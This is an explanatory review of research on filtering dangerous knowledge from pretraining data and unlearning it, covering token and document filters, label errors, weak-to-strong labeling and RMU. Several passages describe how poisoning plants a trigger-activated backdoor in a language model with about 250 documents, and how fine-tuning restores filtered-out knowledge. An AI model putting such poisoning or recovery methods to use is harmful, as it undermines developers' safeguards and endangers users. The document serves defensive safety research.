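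The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The training runs spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the comparison probably extends the baseline's trend below the smallest model trained. Rathi and Radford point out that the trend could also reverse at larger scales if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

Loss also makes these methods look better than they are, because masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. The largest models were therefore also tested on exam questions. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on their scores in other subjects.

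The methods differed more on open-ended questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to common health questions, and the token-filtered model's answers were at least ten times less correct than the baseline's. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect, even though the document classifier had a higher F1 on its own test (0.94) than the token classifier had on its test (0.89). The two scores measure different tasks, and even a correctly labeled document can contain both text that should be removed and text that should be kept.

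In the fine-tuning test, Rathi and Radford compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal representations of the material to be unlearned toward a random direction. They counted the tokens of medical text needed to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the baseline's loss. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*.

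Several differences could explain this. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more than the forget set to miss little, while Rathi and Radford set their thresholds to maximize F1. The two projects also used different subjects, attacks and measures of success. The durability of document filtering evidently depends heavily on how a developer carries it out.

### Can a model refuse questions about something it never learned?

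A developer may want a model to lack dangerous knowledge and also to recognize and decline dangerous questions. Earlier work on toxicity suggested that these goals conflict, because models with less exposure to toxic text were worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests.

The model trained with token removal refused unseen health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests poorly, and refused both almost equally often.

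Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would not work for toxic text, whose words also appear in harmless sentences. A second test supports their explanation. Simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as classifiers using the unfiltered model's, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

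### Filtering in released models

Most frontier labs use basic data filtering as part of their safety measures, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published scores for the same model with and without a filter, which is less common. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

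Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model's ability to exploit software flaws grew with that training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarizes Moonshot's explanation that the ability came from security material in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and fine-tuning, and from security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. This filtering did not cover the original pretraining data.

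Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

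The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3, gaining 48 points with the cuts and 57 without them. The labels may have missed some security material. General coding practice may also teach much of what an attacker needs, in which case even perfect labels for security material would have left a large part of the capability in place. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations. The cuts also could not remove anything that K3 had learned in its own pretraining.

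The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new ranges, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

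## How much do labeling errors weaken a filter?

Moonshot published results for a single filter, and those results cannot show how the filter's errors affect the outcome. Rathi and Radford measured this effect by corrupting the output of their best token classifier by controlled amounts and training a series of models, of up to 521 million parameters, at each level of corruption.

### Flipping labels at random

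With probability r, the experimenters switched the classifier's label for a token from forget to retain, or from retain to forget. The classifier already made mistakes before this. Its accuracy a, the share of tokens on which it agreed with the reference labels, was 0.89. After flipping, a label is correct if the classifier was right and no flip occurred, which has probability a(1 − r), or if the classifier was wrong and a flip corrected it, which has probability r(1 − a). The error rate is therefore

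1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a) = 0.11 + 0.78r.

For r = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.8455 − 0.0055 = 0.149, or about 15%. For r = 0.10, it is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or about 19%. At r = 0.5, each label is as likely to be wrong as right.

Small increases above 11% made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship as a power law between the error rate and the compute slowdown, which is the inverse of the compute ratio. Under a power law, the damage depends on the proportional change in the error rate, and equal steps in r produce smaller and smaller proportional changes:

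| Flip rate r | Error rate | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | |
| 0.05 | 14.9% | 35% |
| 0.10 | 18.8% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 22.7% | 21% |
| 0.20 | 26.6% | 17% |

### Why the first errors cost most

The power law describes the curve but does not explain it. Most of the flips probably do not weaken the filter. If 100 of every 1,000 tokens are medical and the classifier labels every token correctly before any flips, flipping 5% of the labels removes 45 non-medical tokens and lets 5 medical ones through. Losing the 45 can hardly improve the model's predictions of medical text, so the 5 must cause nearly all of the weakening.

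When random label flips let through one in twenty of the tokens a medical classifier would have removed, the model probably learns more medicine from those tokens than from the ones the classifier misses on its own. A good classifier makes most of its mistakes on borderline tokens, such as a term shared by medicine and biochemistry, and some of its apparent mistakes are errors in the reference labels. Random flips occur regardless of the classifier's confidence, so they let through even the most plainly medical tokens, from every branch of medicine.

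A model learns most from its first examples of a subject. Shilov and colleagues saw this when they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish text let through about 7 million tokens, which is a lot given the small vocabulary of children's stories. Later misses mostly repeat words and grammar the model has already seen, so they weaken the filter less.

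The flipping experiment starts at an error rate of 11%, where the curve is already steep, so it cannot show how much a classifier with fewer errors would help. Random flips also only roughly imitate real mistakes. Rathi and Radford therefore compared six real classifiers from different stages of their project, with F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.89. They set each threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, so that only the choice of tokens differed. The classifiers with higher F1 scores generally made better filters.

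Correct labels are much less useful if filtering starts late. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than one applied from the start.

### Lowering the threshold

Rathi and Radford's remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold until it catches nearly all the forget data, accept many false positives, and train a larger model on what remains. Suppose a tenth of a corpus belongs to the forget set, and a mediocre classifier at its ordinary threshold flags 80% of the forget tokens and 5% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold might raise those rates to 99% and 60%, respectively.

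| Left in, per 100 billion tokens | Ordinary threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forget tokens | 2 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Harmless tokens | 85.5 billion | 36 billion |

The lower threshold cuts the remaining forget tokens by a factor of 20 and the remaining harmless tokens by a factor of 2.4. A larger model learns more from each token, so it can recover some of the general ability that a smaller model would lose. It should also learn more from each remaining forget token, but there are far fewer of them.

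Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at a range of thresholds. In large enough models, stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. But at any given size, stricter filters also made the models worse in every domain.

This test used the team's best classifier, so it is only indirect evidence that lowering the threshold helps with bad classifiers. Lowering the threshold helps when the forget tokens a classifier misses still score higher than most harmless tokens. It would not repair the damage in the flipping experiment, because if 5% of labels flip at random after scoring, about 5% of the flagged forget tokens get through at any threshold. It also helps little with a document that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

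### The cost of removing too much

A strict filter does the most damage in subjects close to the forget set. Shilov and colleagues compared two filters on Wikipedia, using 254-million-parameter models. The weak filter removed articles classed as biology, and the strict filter also removed those classed as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows each filtered model's compute ratio, where a low value means strong removal.

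| | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The strict filter removed only slightly more biological ability, but it greatly reduced ability in the neighboring subjects. General knowledge improved under both filters because the models trained for the same number of steps, with more of those steps on history, geography and culture. Removing whole categories is cruder than lowering a threshold, and a classifier that ranked articles by how much biology they taught would probably have preserved more ability in the neighboring subjects.

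Document filters run into this problem sooner than token filters. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. A document filter that let no medical token through would have to discard the other 77%.

A developer with plenty of text can replace what a strict filter removes. In the example above, collecting 2.4 times as much raw text would restore the 85.5 billion harmless tokens and let through 0.24 billion forget tokens, still far fewer than 2 billion. A developer who already uses all the suitable text can't do this. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, so a corpus of 24 trillion tokens is enough for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. If a filter removes half of that corpus, the rest is enough for 600 billion parameters.

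More compute does not solve the shortage. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters meant to improve the quality of training data when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. It concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all, because even low-quality text becomes worth keeping. A safety filter has a different purpose, and a developer may accept a weaker model in exchange for a safer one. But the finding weakens the case for Rathi and Radford's remedy of using a larger model to make up for lost text, because a larger model could also have learned more from the harmless text that the filter removed.

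### Do larger models need better filters?

Research on data poisoning suggests that labeling errors do weaken a filter. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

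The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all at the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Planting 100 documents failed, but planting 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the team poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests.

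Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate classifiers. Suppose 250 missed documents were enough to teach a dangerous skill, and one document in 10,000 belonged to the forget set. A corpus of 10 million documents would contain 1,000 forget documents, and a filter with 75% recall would miss 250 of them. With 20 times as many documents, the filter would need 98.75% recall to miss the same number. It would need 99.99% recall for the 23.6 billion documents of Essential-Web.

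Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this, because their filters became more effective as the models grew, widening the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. They scaled the training data along with the models, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as many medical tokens that the filters missed as their smallest. If only the number of misses mattered, the filters should have become less effective.

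### Falling behind and still improving

The conflict is partly about what "more effective" means. The compute ratio compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, which also improves with scale. Suppose the loss on medical text is A·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and B·C^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is the training compute. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models have the smaller exponent, so β < α. If we set the two losses equal, the unfiltered compute needed to match a filtered model is proportional to C^(β/α), and the compute ratio is proportional to C^(β/α − 1).

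If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the compute ratio to a tenth. But matching the larger filtered model would still take ten times as much unfiltered compute as matching the smaller one. The larger filtered model is further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but it is better at medicine than the smaller filtered model. Someone worried about weapons cares mainly about the absolute level of ability, and a falling compute ratio does not guarantee that this level stays low.

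### A trigger and a body of knowledge

The two groups of experiments also taught their models different things. A backdoor is a single rule, and all 250 planted documents demonstrate it, while 250 missed documents about pathogens might cover 250 different topics and show the model each fact only once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors take more examples. However, the rest of the corpus helps the model learn from missed documents, which it doesn't do for planted ones. A model that has learned general biology needs less additional text to learn virology than one starting from nothing.

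The broad effects of bad data seem to depend on its share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a random fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the damage to a model's predictions of clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly C·ε^a, where C and a are fitted constants that both grew with model size. At low poisoning rates, a larger C means more damage and a larger a means less, so the result does not give a simple rule for whether larger models are more fragile. The damage measured here, a loss of general ability, also differs from the harm of a missed forget document, which adds an ability.

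*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews evidence that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering out niche topics. A plausible explanation is that a few documents missed by the filter may contain most of what there is to know about a narrow technique, but cannot cover a whole field. The paper lists as open problems how much data is needed to teach a dangerous capability and how that amount changes with scale.

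### How much text restores a filtered subject?

Glarou and Jaggi studied deliberate attacks, but their results are some of the closest evidence on this question. They fine-tuned filtered models on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens each model needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. The last column compares that number with the size of the model's pretraining data, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

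| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 0.001% |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The number of tokens barely changed while the models grew ninefold, which looks much like Souly and colleagues' result. At 5,000 tokens per paper, 100,000 tokens is 20 papers. If 20 missed papers could have the same effect during pretraining, no realistic document filter would be accurate enough.

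Medical papers that a filter misses probably teach a model less than the same papers would in a fine-tuning attack. The attacker presents the papers together, after all other training, at the learning rate that works best. Missed documents are scattered among billions of others, and later training can weaken what the model learned from them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly eroded their language-switching backdoor. A model can also match the loss on PubMed without learning as much medicine, because part of the loss reflects how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested their filtered models on exam questions, found that the models substantially resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

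### The untested range

None of these experiments shows how label errors affect a frontier model. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models of up to 1.8 billion parameters but flipped labels only for models of up to 521 million. Souly and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they tested planted triggers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger, but Constantin reports only a comparison of one set of cuts with no cuts, which did not vary the error rate.

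Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse for very capable models. This possibility remains open, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

They think filtering would still be useful after such a reversal. A model that lacks the background knowledge would have to work through a dangerous problem at length in its written reasoning, giving monitoring software more chances to catch it. Monitoring works only where the developer runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run it without a monitor, so label errors matter more for open-weight models.

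## Can a good classifier be trained from weak labels?

A developer who can't get better labels may still get a better classifier, because a model trained on faulty labels can become more accurate than the labels. When the errors are random, this happens because they average out, as in the results on noisy labels above. But weak labels usually come from keyword lists and small models, whose errors depend on the text.

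### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with pairs of language models. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student usually made fewer errors than the teacher. They designed the experiment to model humans supervising more capable AI systems, but it also models a developer training a classifier on a weaker classifier's output.

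Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR). The ceiling in the formula is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A student that only matches its teacher has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels has a PGR of 1. In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 56.6% of test images right. A student built on a newer vision model got 64.2% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 0.415.

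Results varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Burns and colleagues also tried a training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

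Recognizing that a document is about virology is probably much like the language tasks, but judging whether it would help someone build a weapon may be closer to the preference task, where the students gained least.

### Newer results

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents to look for better methods. Their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired a teacher of half a billion parameters with a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

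The agents had no correct labels, but they could submit unlimited attempts to a server that had them and returned a PGR for each attempt. A developer whose labels are all weak has no such server. One of the agents' methods also failed to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production data, where its half-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think they may not have elicited enough of the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of prompting it to pick the better answer.

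Students do worse when the teacher labels data unlike its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with 19 kinds of image corruption, and for 11 of them the student was less accurate than its teacher.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes one reason a student model may fail to outperform the weak teacher that labels its training data. Most photographs of cows show pastures, so a weak teacher may rely on the background. If photographs with an unusual background make up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data it labels, the student always beats the teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and it can vanish even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on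 the examples it is most confident about recovered much of the lost advantage. A weapons filter faces a similar mismatch when experts label scientific papers but the classifier must sort web pages.

### Which errors does a student copy?

A student that reproduced every one of its teacher's labels would have a PGR of zero, and ordinary training on unlimited data should produce such a student. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

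They also ran three versions of an experiment with simple classifiers on science questions:

- The teacher used a subset of the student's own input features, so the student could reproduce its labels. The student gained little.
- The experimenters flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- The experimenters added random flips to the first teacher's labels. The student got back to about that teacher's accuracy before the flips.

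Training removed the random errors and kept the ones the student could predict.

A student also gains more from a teacher whose errors differ from its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and measured how similar each pair's predictions were, beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce by chance. This similarity correlated with the student's gain at −0.85, or at −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

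### Why wrong labels get corrected

A keyword rule gives the same wrong label to the same document every time, so the theory of random label noise does not cover it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead start from which documents resemble one another. Let N(x) be the neighbors of document x, for example its paraphrases, and let N(U) be all the neighbors of a set of documents U. For two sets A and B, the data satisfies (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q also satisfies

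P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

If a part of B makes up more than a minimum share q of B, its neighbors must make up a share of A that is more than c times as large. For correcting labels, B is the correctly labeled documents of one true class and A is the mislabeled documents of that class. The condition only has to hold for subsets on which a student of the given type could be right.

Suppose the student gives every document the same answer as its neighbors. Let u be the share of correctly labeled documents that it classifies correctly, and v the same share for mislabeled documents. The student also correctly classifies any mislabeled document next to one it gets right, so v > cu. A student that learns the correct labels must therefore contradict some of the wrong ones.

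For example, suppose labelers wrongly mark 200 of 1,000 forget documents as harmless, and the student correctly classifies 95% of the other 800. If c is 0.8, the student also correctly classifies at least 152 (76%) of the mislabeled documents. It therefore makes at most 88 errors (40 + 48), compared with the labelers' 200. If c is only 0.1, the student is guaranteed to classify only 19 of the mislabeled documents correctly, and it could make as many as 221 errors.

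The general bound follows in a few lines. Let α be the share of mislabeled documents, D the student's rate of disagreement with the weak labels, and E its true error rate. With two classes,

D = (1 − α)(1 − u) + αv

E = (1 − α)(1 − u) + α(1 − v),

and subtracting gives E = D + α(1 − 2v). Lang and colleagues require α to be less than one half, q to be small enough, and D to be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Together these conditions ensure that u is at least 3/4, so v > 3c/4 and

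E < D + α(1 − 3c/2).

The full theorem adds a term for documents on which the student disagrees with some of their neighbors. A second theorem covers documents with no label. If the student is wrong about many of these, it must also be wrong about their labeled neighbors. Most of those neighbors have correct labels, so the errors raise the training loss.

### When the theory predicts failure

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews with a very crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The student's error rates below are the worst of five runs.

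| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error, labeled reviews | Student's error, unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was strong. On positive reviews, where expansion was weaker and the teacher was wrong a third of the time, the student did slightly worse than the teacher. In both classes, the student did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher could not label because they contained neither word.

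A student that only counts words might do no better than its teacher. It could reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. The same could happen if a developer labeled documents with a blocklist and trained a word-counting classifier on those labels.

Correction also fails when the mislabeled documents mostly resemble one another. If labelers miss nearly every protocol written in a certain style, those protocols have few correctly labeled neighbors, so c is small. c is hard to measure in advance because measuring it requires correct labels, and checking every possible subset is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues estimated c by retraining the student on many samples and taking the worst case.

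One method found by Anthropic's agents scores each example partly by how many of its nearest neighbors in the student's internal representation have the same weak label, then trains on the top-scoring half. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Isolated wrong labels score low, but wrong labels score high when their neighbors have the same wrong label.

### Labeling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

Rathi and Radford describe their medical token classifier as a kind of weak-to-strong generalization. Labeled documents are fairly easy to find, but labeled tokens are not, so they made their own token labels using a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active for any one token. Many of these features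 respond to a recognizable theme.

They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, and labeled tokens in three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded features with poorly fitting descriptions, 600 remained.
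2. They labeled a token medical if at least two of the 600 features were very active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above average.
3. They extended the label to any adjacent token on which at least one of the features was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

Requiring two features reduces false positives. One feature responds to health and medical information in general, so a nonmedical biochemistry term can activate it. The third step extends the labels to whole phrases, so that all of "insert the catheter" is labeled medical. Rathi and Radford chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results.

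Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million of these labeled tokens, half of them medical, to train a classifier that could label the whole corpus with less compute. Simple classifiers are also better at this task than sparse autoencoders. The meaning of a word can depend on what follows it, so they trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They then fitted a linear classifier to the two models' combined activations for each token. They chose a linear classifier partly because it is less likely to learn accidental patterns in noisy labels.

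| Model under the classifier | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large (395 million parameters) | 0.812 |
| Small model trained to fill in missing words (65 million) | 0.834 |
| Two-directional model (61 million in each direction) | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.877 |
| Larger version (113 million) | 0.885 |
| Final version (224 million) | 0.894 |

Small models built for the task beat a general one several times their size. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's imperfect labels.

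### Coarse labels

An autoencoder may have no suitable features for a subject harder than medicine, so Rathi and Radford also tried the coarse labels described earlier, which Claude Sonnet 4 assigned to whole documents or sentences. Classifiers trained on these labels agreed with the autoencoder's token labels almost as often as a classifier trained on token labels did. The resulting filters were slightly less effective, and the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data.

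Coarse labels work well even though document labels are wrong for many tokens. In documents that Rathi and Radford's document classifier flags as medical, the autoencoder marks only about half of the tokens as medical. But the wrong labels fall mostly on words that are common everywhere. "The" and "because" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so their labels conflict and the classifier learns little from them. "Catheter" appears almost entirely in medical documents, so its labels rarely conflict. Words such as "participants" are probably harder, since they are typical of medical papers without being medical, and document labels do little to distinguish them from medical terms.

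### Weak labels for tokens and for documents

The second test used labels that were fine-grained but came from a much weaker model. Rathi and Radford built a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter language model, using up to half of their labeled data. They used this classifier to label the other half, then trained a classifier on their 224-million-parameter model with those labels. The larger classifier outperformed the weak one at classifying tokens but was consistently worse at classifying whole documents.

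Rathi and Radford do not explain the difference, but there are several plausible reasons. The token classifier had far more labels, because half of the data is about 4 million tokens but only 64,000 documents, so random errors had more chance to average out. Tokens also probably have more useful neighbors in Lang and colleagues' sense. The same medical term occurs in thousands of similar sentences, and the weak model is likely to label most of them correctly. Documents are rarely that similar to each other. Many of the errors are also probably in documents with a moderate amount of medical content, where the correct label depends on the definition's cutoff and nearby documents are borderline too.

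There was also less room for improvement with documents. The document classifier trained on the original labels had an F1 of 0.94, so a weak one may already have been close to the best achievable score. That would explain a small gain, but not why the student did worse than its teacher. Training the token classifier on only 64,000 labels would show how much of its success came from the number of labels.

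The result gives developers with poor labels another reason to filter tokens. However, it comes from one subject and one pair of model sizes, and both models had learned medicine from ordinary text before classifier training began.

### Does the labeler have to be more capable than the model?

Rathi and Radford point out that their labelers were far more capable than the models they trained. Gemma 2 has five times as many parameters as their largest filtered model, and Claude Sonnet 4 is much stronger than Gemma 2. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data. Rathi and Radford leave open how much computation it takes to produce reliable labels for a model of a given size.

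The labeler may only need to recognize the unwanted text, not match the new model at everything. A company's previous model can presumably recognize a virology paper about as well as its next model can. A weaker labeler is a more serious problem for text whose usefulness is not obvious from its topic, because a more capable model might combine facts from several harmless-looking documents in ways the labeler could not predict.

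A stronger student could correct some of a weaker labeler's mistakes. However, Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the errors of more capable models overlap more, even between models from different developers. If students gain most from teachers whose errors differ from their own, weak-to-strong training may bring smaller gains as models improve.

Another option is to have people check a handful of examples carefully. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect spam and dishonest answers, using only 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) by about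 0.05 on both tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

These experiments used few positive examples, but the positive and negative labels were all known to be correct. In a pretraining corpus, the examples treated as negative would include unlabeled forget documents. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested only on cases that the underlying model could answer correctly, and they note that spam is a simple concept for a modern model.

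Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and looks for a concept that the model already represents clearly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that the method may find the wrong concept, such as sentiment or political leaning. It lists imbalanced training data as another problem, because without labels nobody knows how many examples of each kind the data contains. A forget set that makes up one document in 10,000 would be an extreme case of imbalance.

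## Can unlearning work from an incomplete list of what to forget?

Unlearning might do better than filtering with the same incomplete labels, because it starts from a model that has already learned from every forget document, listed or not. A change that undoes what the model learned from the listed documents might also undo what it learned from the unlisted ones.

### How representation misdirection works

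The usual unlearning method for dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU fine-tunes a model on forget text and retain text together. Let M(x) be the activations at one middle layer when the model reads text x, and let M₀(x) be the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write the two losses as

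forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over the forget examples

retain loss = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over the retain examples.

Training minimizes the forget loss plus γ times the retain loss. Here u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it the activations should go.

The forget loss gives every forget example the same target. As the loss falls, the middle layer passes on the same meaningless signal whatever the forget text says, which leaves later layers little information to use. A true description of a virus and a false one would have the same target, so the forget examples mainly teach the model which inputs to scramble. Without the retain examples, which teach it which inputs to leave alone, the model could satisfy the forget loss by scrambling everything.

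The two sets therefore work much like a classifier's training data, with scrambling as the response to one class. The direction of the scrambling matters less. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthful answers, and the models still unlearned. They also scored higher on a truthfulness test.

### Why retraining can fail

Much unlearning research began with privacy, where people ask a company to delete their data. In that case the list of data to forget is complete, and the ideal result is the model the company would get by retraining without that data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a different problem, in which a developer learns that someone has corrupted part of the training data, finds only some of the corrupted examples, and wants to undo the effect of all of them. Retraining without the listed examples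 is no longer ideal here, because the model would still be trained on the corrupted examples the developer missed.

Retraining without the found examples removes only the influence of those examples, a result that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. The new model still trains on the corrupted examples that nobody found, so it can learn the same bad behavior again. Any method that approximates retraining with less compute has the same flaw.

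Goel and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a small white patch to 500 training images (1% of the total) and relabeled them all as the same class. The classifier learned to predict that class whenever the patch appeared. Retraining without the poisoned images that had been identified did not help when fewer than 80% had been found. Even at 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, all examples of the same rule, like the planted documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

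Another experiment swapped the labels on half the cat images and half the dog images. Here, retraining helped steadily more as the share of mislabeled images that had been found grew.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, did remove the poison when only 10% of the poisoned images had been found. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the found examples than to the rest of the data. But it also lowered accuracy on unrelated images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by about nine percentage points, and it did not reduce the model's confusion between cats and dogs. That confusion was spread more evenly across the network, while the poison depended on a few parameters, some of which were hundreds of times more important to the found images than to the others.

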